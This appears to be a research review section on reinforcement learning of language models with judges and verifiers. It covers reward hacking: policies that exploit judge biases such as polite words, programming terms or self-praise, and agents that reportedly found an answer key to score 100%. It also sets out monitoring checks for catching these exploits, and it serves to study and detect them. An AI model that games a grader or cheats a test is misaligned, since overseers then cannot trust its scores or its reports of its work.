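Zhang and colleagues conclude that moral reasoning doesn't inherently require methods that preserve diversity. DAPO's results support this conclusion, but FlowRL beat plain GRPO in every column. DAPO also differs from GRPO in its sampling and clipping, so its lead is weak evidence about the effect of diversity itself.

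The scores also don't measure whether the policy still expresses a range of views after training. A rubric rewards a response for considering the right people and trade-offs, and responses with opposite conclusions can do this equally well. A policy could therefore raise its average score while always reaching the same verdict on a given dilemma. Checking for this would require sampling many responses to each dilemma and comparing their conclusions with the range of human opinion.

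In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) tested whether rewarding good arguments improves moral judgment. They took 156 dilemmas from classic novels and used a logic solver to confirm that the two duties in each one conflict. A 4-billion-parameter Gemma model wrote eight arguments per prompt from an assigned ethical framework, such as utilitarianism. The same model compared every pair in both orders, and a preference that changed with the order counted as a tie. They subtracted the average reward of the other arguments from each argument's reward and didn't divide by the standard deviation.

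| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of options, ambiguous dilemmas | 14.3% | 6.6% |
| Indirect answers to requests for advice | 25.5% | 6.2% |
| Sides with the narrator from both perspectives | 45.3% | 44.0% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% |
| Picks the correct moral of a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% |

The model became more decisive and more consistent without judging better. Each version of the experiment had only one training run, but the same pattern appeared in two variants, one with synthetic dilemmas and one that also trained the model's hidden reasoning. The division can't explain this pattern because the experiment didn't use it. The reward measured how well an argument supports a position. When the untrained judge chose a winner between two human-written arguments that people had rated almost equally, it agreed with the human preference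 only 55% of the time. No run trained against an independent judge or a panel of people, so the experiment can't separate the effect of self-judging from that of rewarding arguments.

Another approach is to change what counts as a good response. *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models* (2026) uses GRPO to reward a single response for covering several human perspectives and keeping them distinct. Removing the reward for distinctness largely preserved coverage but made the perspectives much more repetitive, and weighting coverage five to one over distinctness gave the best balance. If every response sets out the main views, the policy can settle on one kind of response without leaving out minority views. This works when a user asks what people think about euthanasia, but not when the model must either carry out or refuse a contested request, because one side's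 preference has to prevail.

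## Detecting errors that the model learns to exploit

Under any scoring standard, training reinforces the responses that score well, including those that score well by mistake. If a judge's mistakes consistently favour answers with a certain feature, such as a confident tone, the policy can get more reward by writing that way more often, which researchers call *reward hacking*. This can happen without any intent, as long as some samples have the feature and score higher because of it.

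### When the group comparison cancels a bias

Suppose a judge adds a bonus b to every response with some feature, and a share h of the group has it. The bonus raises the group's mean by hb, so before any division by the standard deviation it changes the advantages by

(1 − h)b for responses with the feature, and −hb for those without it

In a group where only some responses have the feature, the bonus raises their rewards by b relative to the others. If every response has the feature, the bonus cancels and training stops reinforcing the habit. But this doesn't undo the habit, because the group has no response without the feature to compare against.

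The same bias matters more when the responses are closer in quality. In the table, the bonus is 0.3, half the group has the feature, and the feature is unrelated to quality.

| Standard deviation of true quality | Share of reward variance due to the feature | Lead of responses with the feature, standardized |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 20% | 0.89 |
| 0.1 | 69% | 1.66 |

A preference that did no visible harm early in training can therefore dominate later, once the policy's responses are more alike, even though the judge hasn't changed. Without the division, the lead stays at 0.3, but the shares of the variance are the same.

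### Which errors a policy finds first

A policy can only exploit an error that it sometimes triggers. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) define a feature's *exposure* as how often the policy produces it multiplied by how often the judge wrongly accepts it. In a batch of 256 responses, a feature that appears in 2% of responses and is wrongly accepted 60% of the time receives about 3.1 undeserved rewards per step. A feature that appears in 0.5% and is wrongly accepted 90% of the time receives only about 1.2, even though the judge is worse at catching it.

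They tested this on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, with language model judges marking its answers to math problems. The model almost never produced the known exploits by itself (19 times in 174,760 responses), so they first added examples of 14 kinds to its fine-tuning data. The model then learned to exploit the judge in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first pattern it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12 runs, but the highest false-positive rate in only six. A judge's overall accuracy predicted exploitation poorly. On hard problems, the model exploited one judge with 97.9% accuracy in all three runs and another with 93.3% accuracy in only one.

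All the exploitation happened on hard problems, where the judges at first accepted about 20% of responses, compared with about 65% on easy ones. At these rates, an accepted response in a group of eight has an advantage of 1.87 on a hard problem and 0.69 on an easy one. Lyu and colleagues attribute this gap to group normalization, but subtracting the mean alone produces most of it, since the advantages would be 0.80 and 0.35 without dividing by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean also means that an exploit that works half the time scores above average on a hard problem but below average on an easy one.

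The two sets of problems also came from different sources, and planting exploits differs from letting them emerge. The result is therefore better evidence about which exploit comes first than about how often exploitation happens.

### Delay, stall or collapse

In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) put specific errors into an otherwise perfect verifier and trained two models on sums of decimal numbers, with four responses per question. The table shows how often the trained models got a new sum right on the first attempt.

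| Error in the verifier | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects correct answers in a common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the correct one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain polite word | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing a certain programming term | 0.6% | 2.0% |

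When the verifier rejected a format, it did little harm because the policy learned to avoid that format. Training stalled when the verifier accepted near misses, because by about step 50 it accepted almost every response and most groups had no differences in reward. With the polite word, the models added it to mostly sound solutions, and rewards within groups again stopped differing. With the programming term, the models began to write imitation programs and make up the output.

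To explain the difference, Egashira and colleagues define a feature's *conditional advantage* as the average advantage that responses with the feature would have under a perfect verifier. It measures whether the feature tends to accompany correct answers, not how much undeserved reward it earns. They then train 51 models, each with a different three-word phrase as the trigger. Four of these runs show the pattern.

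| Conditional advantage | Initial frequency | Final success rate |
|---|---|---|
| +0.27 | 12.1% | 68% |
| +0.21 | 5.1% | 72% |
| −0.14 | 5.9% | 89% |
| −0.13 | 12.8% | 2% |

Gupta and Joshi summarize the result by saying that harm follows conditional advantage times initial frequency. Both factors matter, but their product doesn't correctly rank these four runs by harm. Phrases that accompany correct answers stalled training whether they were common or rare, while phrases that accompany mistakes ruined it when common and had almost no effect when rare. Egashira and colleagues suggest that rare phrases that accompany mistakes disappear because the true reward doesn't reinforce them. That explanation is incomplete, since every response with the phrase received the full reward and so never had a negative advantage.

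When the verifier accepted wrong answers containing the programming term only half the time, the models didn't exploit the error, and training was only slightly slower than with no error. This is probably because such an answer earns 0.5 on average, which is above the group mean at the start, when about 20% of answers are correct, but below it once the policy solves more than half the problems. At 80% acceptance, the Qwen run began to collapse, then partly recovered after about step 100.

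The verifier's initial error rate was a poor predictor of training results. A verifier that accepted near misses on only one side of the correct answer made fewer errors at first than one that accepted them on both sides, but it led to worse results. A verifier that ruins training for one policy can also be harmless to another. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the programming term, so it learned as if the verifier were perfect.

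### The same problem with judges and reward models

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus of 0.5 to a judge's score whenever a response had a chosen feature. They trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on health questions and on instruction following. The model exploited the bonus in six of the eight combinations of feature and task. The odds ratio in the table comes from the first 60 steps and is above 1 if the feature was more common in successful responses.

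| Task | Feature | Odds ratio | Exploitation began at step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Health | Tone | 1.02 | 68 |
| Health | Particular words | 0.91 | 91 |
| Health | Self-praise | 0.57 | 460 |
| Instructions | Particular words | 1.09 | 116 |
| Instructions | Format | 0.86 | 301 |
| Instructions | Self-praise | 0.53 | 478 |

Within each task, the policy found features sooner if they tended to accompany good responses, which fits the arithmetic results. On the health task, self-praise was the most harmful feature and the slowest to appear, so a short pilot run would have missed it. HealthBench scores were 47.4 after training without a bonus and 36.1 after training with the bonus for self-praise, below the untrained model's 42.8.

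Errors that nobody planted can also become more common during training. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical rubrics. Every 25 steps, they took the criteria that the training judge had newly marked as met and had three stronger models check them. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of these criteria that all three models rejected rose from 39% to 65%. With the more accurate GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 21%.

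Using a better judge didn't correct for flaws in the rubric. After training with GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while the same judges without the rubric preferred the original model on 78.4%. The trained model's answers were more complete but longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the rubric's weight rewarded including something, and only 9% rewarded avoiding errors or other faults.

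### Limiting the steps, or penalizing exploits as they appear

An early remedy was to train on preferences only briefly. In *DeepSeek-R1*, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the final stage of reinforcement learning, because more steps with them may lead to reward hacking. In one of their runs, the reward kept rising while performance on programming contests fell. The short final phase still coincided with large gains on preference benchmarks, including a rise from 75.6 to 92.3 on Arena-Hard. But 400 steps is not always safe, since the small model in the bonus experiments exploited three features within 120 steps.

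Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, try to lengthen training instead. Every five steps, a large language model reads 32 recent responses with their scores and looks for undesirable habits among those that beat their group's average. It can add one written penalty at a time. A smaller judge checks every response against the current list, and the reward becomes

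reward model's score − 0.5 × number of penalties triggered

The Dynalize method drops a penalty when none of the sampled responses triggers it. The researchers trained a 35-billion-parameter Qwen model for 200 steps on counselling and creative writing and tracked its scores on outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Reward model only, best and final | With penalties, best and final |
|---|---|---|
| MindEval (counselling) | 3.69, then 3.37 | 3.92, then 3.80 |
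| EQ-Bench (creative writing) | 58.9, then 54.8 | 62.1, then 60.5 |

Without penalties, the reward model's score kept rising while the benchmark scores fell, much as in the image experiments behind Pref-GRPO. About 60% of counselling replies eventually started with the same word, and nearly all the stories shared one theme. The penalties reduced the decline but didn't eliminate it.

Retraining the reward model on about 15,000 pairs that illustrated the discovered habits didn't prevent exploitation. Its accuracy on test data rose only from 78.5% to 78.6%, and the policy learned mostly different exploits. Scoring whole conversations instead of single replies didn't prevent exploitation either.

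Dynalize can only penalize what is already visible in the responses. A penalty that applies equally to all sixteen responses in a group cancels out when they are compared, just as a bonus would. The penalty therefore has to be introduced while some responses still lack the penalized habit.

### Why error rates go out of date

A verifier's false-positive rate can rise without any change to the verifier. Suppose it accepts 90% of wrong answers with a certain feature, accepts 5% of other wrong answers, and rejects 10% of correct answers.

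| Share of wrong answers with the feature | False-positive rate | J |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 7% | 0.83 |
| 50% | 48% | 0.43 |
| 90% | 82% | 0.09 |

A correction based on the first row would be badly wrong by the last row. J also stays positive throughout, even though responses with the feature keep receiving undeserved reward, so a positive J doesn't rule out exploitation.

### What to check during training

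No single check catches every exploit, but several cheap ones can show when an expensive one is due.

| Check | What it reveals | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted labels on current responses | Changes in both error rates, including unexpected exploits | Rare features and mistakes the labellers share |
| A second judge kept out of training | Gains that only the training judge recognizes | Weaknesses common to both judges |
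| Scoring the same groups twice | Random error that has grown relative to real differences | Any bias the judge applies consistently |
| Tie rate | Groups in which the judge accepts everything | Whether the responses deserve it |
| Length, format and common phrases | Habits spreading across unrelated prompts | Exploits of meaning, such as invented facts |
| Training reward minus audited quality | Reward that grows without improvement | Faults in the audit itself |

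*Trusted labels* are the most informative check and the most expensive. With 100 wrong responses per audit, a rise in the false-positive rate from 5% to 20% is easy to detect, since the 95% interval for the difference is about ±9 points. But a feature that appears in 1% of responses will be absent from a random sample of 100 about 37% of the time. Labeling some extra responses with large positive advantages helps, because training is about to reinforce those responses, but they should be left out when estimating the error rates.

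The trainer should have a second judge score the same responses as the training judge and track how the difference between their scores changes. But judges share many mistakes. Gupta and Joshi describe a policy whose outputs also misled the judge the researchers had treated as the standard. A trainer who repeatedly picks checkpoints by the second judge's scores is also gradually optimizing against that judge.

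Scoring the same groups of responses twice gives two sets of advantages. Their correlation is roughly SNR/(1 + SNR), so a value below 0.5 means that random error makes up more than half of the variance. A consistent bias counts as signal, so exploiting it can raise the correlation. Scoring reworded versions of the responses is a better way to detect exploitation. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 43% of a policy's gain in reward vanished when the researchers rephrased its responses.

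The tie rate rises when the policy masters its prompts, but also when it learns to get any response accepted, whatever its quality. The labelled sample of tied groups recommended earlier can distinguish between these two cases.

Length and format take almost no effort to log. The most useful figure is the difference in how often a feature appears in responses with positive and negative advantages, because it shows what training is currently reinforcing. That difference disappears when every response has the feature, so the trainer also needs to track the feature's overall frequency. A change doesn't prove exploitation, since better answers may be longer.

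The gap between reward and audited quality matters mainly when it grows. Gupta and Joshi report a case in which faulty unit tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points without affecting accuracy on new problems.

Two further checks need no quality labels. A trainer can plant an item that no honest answer can pass. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) describes agents that found the answer key and scored 100%, while clean runs scored between 35% and 89%. The cheating was exposed because the agents passed an item that happened to be impossible. A planted item only catches exploits that work on it. A language model can also read the training log for changes over time. Wang and colleagues built an agent to do this, and in their six runs it dated the start of exploitation to within 20 steps on average. All six runs contained exploitation, so the test didn't measure how often the agent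 would raise a false alarm.

### When to stop or measure again

Checks have to be frequent because exploits spread quickly. In five of those six runs, the feature became at least 40% more common within 100 steps after exploitation began. Running the less demanding checks at every step and auditing labels every 25 to 50 steps is a reasonable starting point. These intervals and the rules below are judgement calls rather than tested thresholds.

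The trainer should re-estimate the error rates after any change to the judge or the prompts, and whenever the tie rate, response length or acceptance rate moves outside its earlier range. If the training reward rises over two audits while audited quality stays flat, it makes sense to pause training and read the highest-scoring responses. If audited quality falls by more than its margin of error, the trainer should stop the run and return to a checkpoint from before the exploited feature spread.

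Monitoring is still needed after one exploit is repaired. When Lyu and colleagues blocked the first pattern that a policy had exploited, the policy exploited another, and exploitation began only 10 to 20 steps later than before. Occasional use of a trusted verifier helps in milder cases. Egashira and colleagues found that using a perfect verifier at every tenth step mostly rescued the stalled runs, but preventing collapse required using it at every second step. In most cases the models kept producing the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning.

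### Auditing without a trusted label

Tests that change only the form of a response, like Xin's, can be used even for contested values, where there may be no label that everyone trusts. The score of an essay on assisted dying, for example, shouldn't depend on its layout or the order of its points. The trainer can also request equally careful essays for and against, and check whether the judge consistently favours one side. Whatever the essays conclude, the trainer can still check their factual claims.

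The trainer should record approval separately for each group of raters. If one group makes up 80% of raters and its approval rises from 60% to 70%, while the other group's falls from 60% to 40%, the average still rises from 60% to 64%. At each audit, the trainer can also compare the range of conclusions the policy reaches on a dilemma with the starting model's range. Some narrowing may be intended, but the trainer should know about it.

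When the reward comes from a written rubric, the policy itself provides another signal. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy answer with the rubric in its prompt, then measure how much less probable those answers are without it. This gap narrows as training makes the policy follow the rubric unprompted. In their four main runs, the gap tracked the stronger judges' scores closely, with correlations from 0.91 to 0.97. Under the weak judge, it stopped narrowing at about the time those scores peaked. Under the strong judge, it kept narrowing to the end, even though judges without the rubric preferred the original model. The gap can show that the policy has stopped learning the rubric, but not that the rubric leaves out something people care about. To detect such omissions, the trainer has to ask people from each affected group to compare current responses with the starting model's, without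 showing them the rubric.
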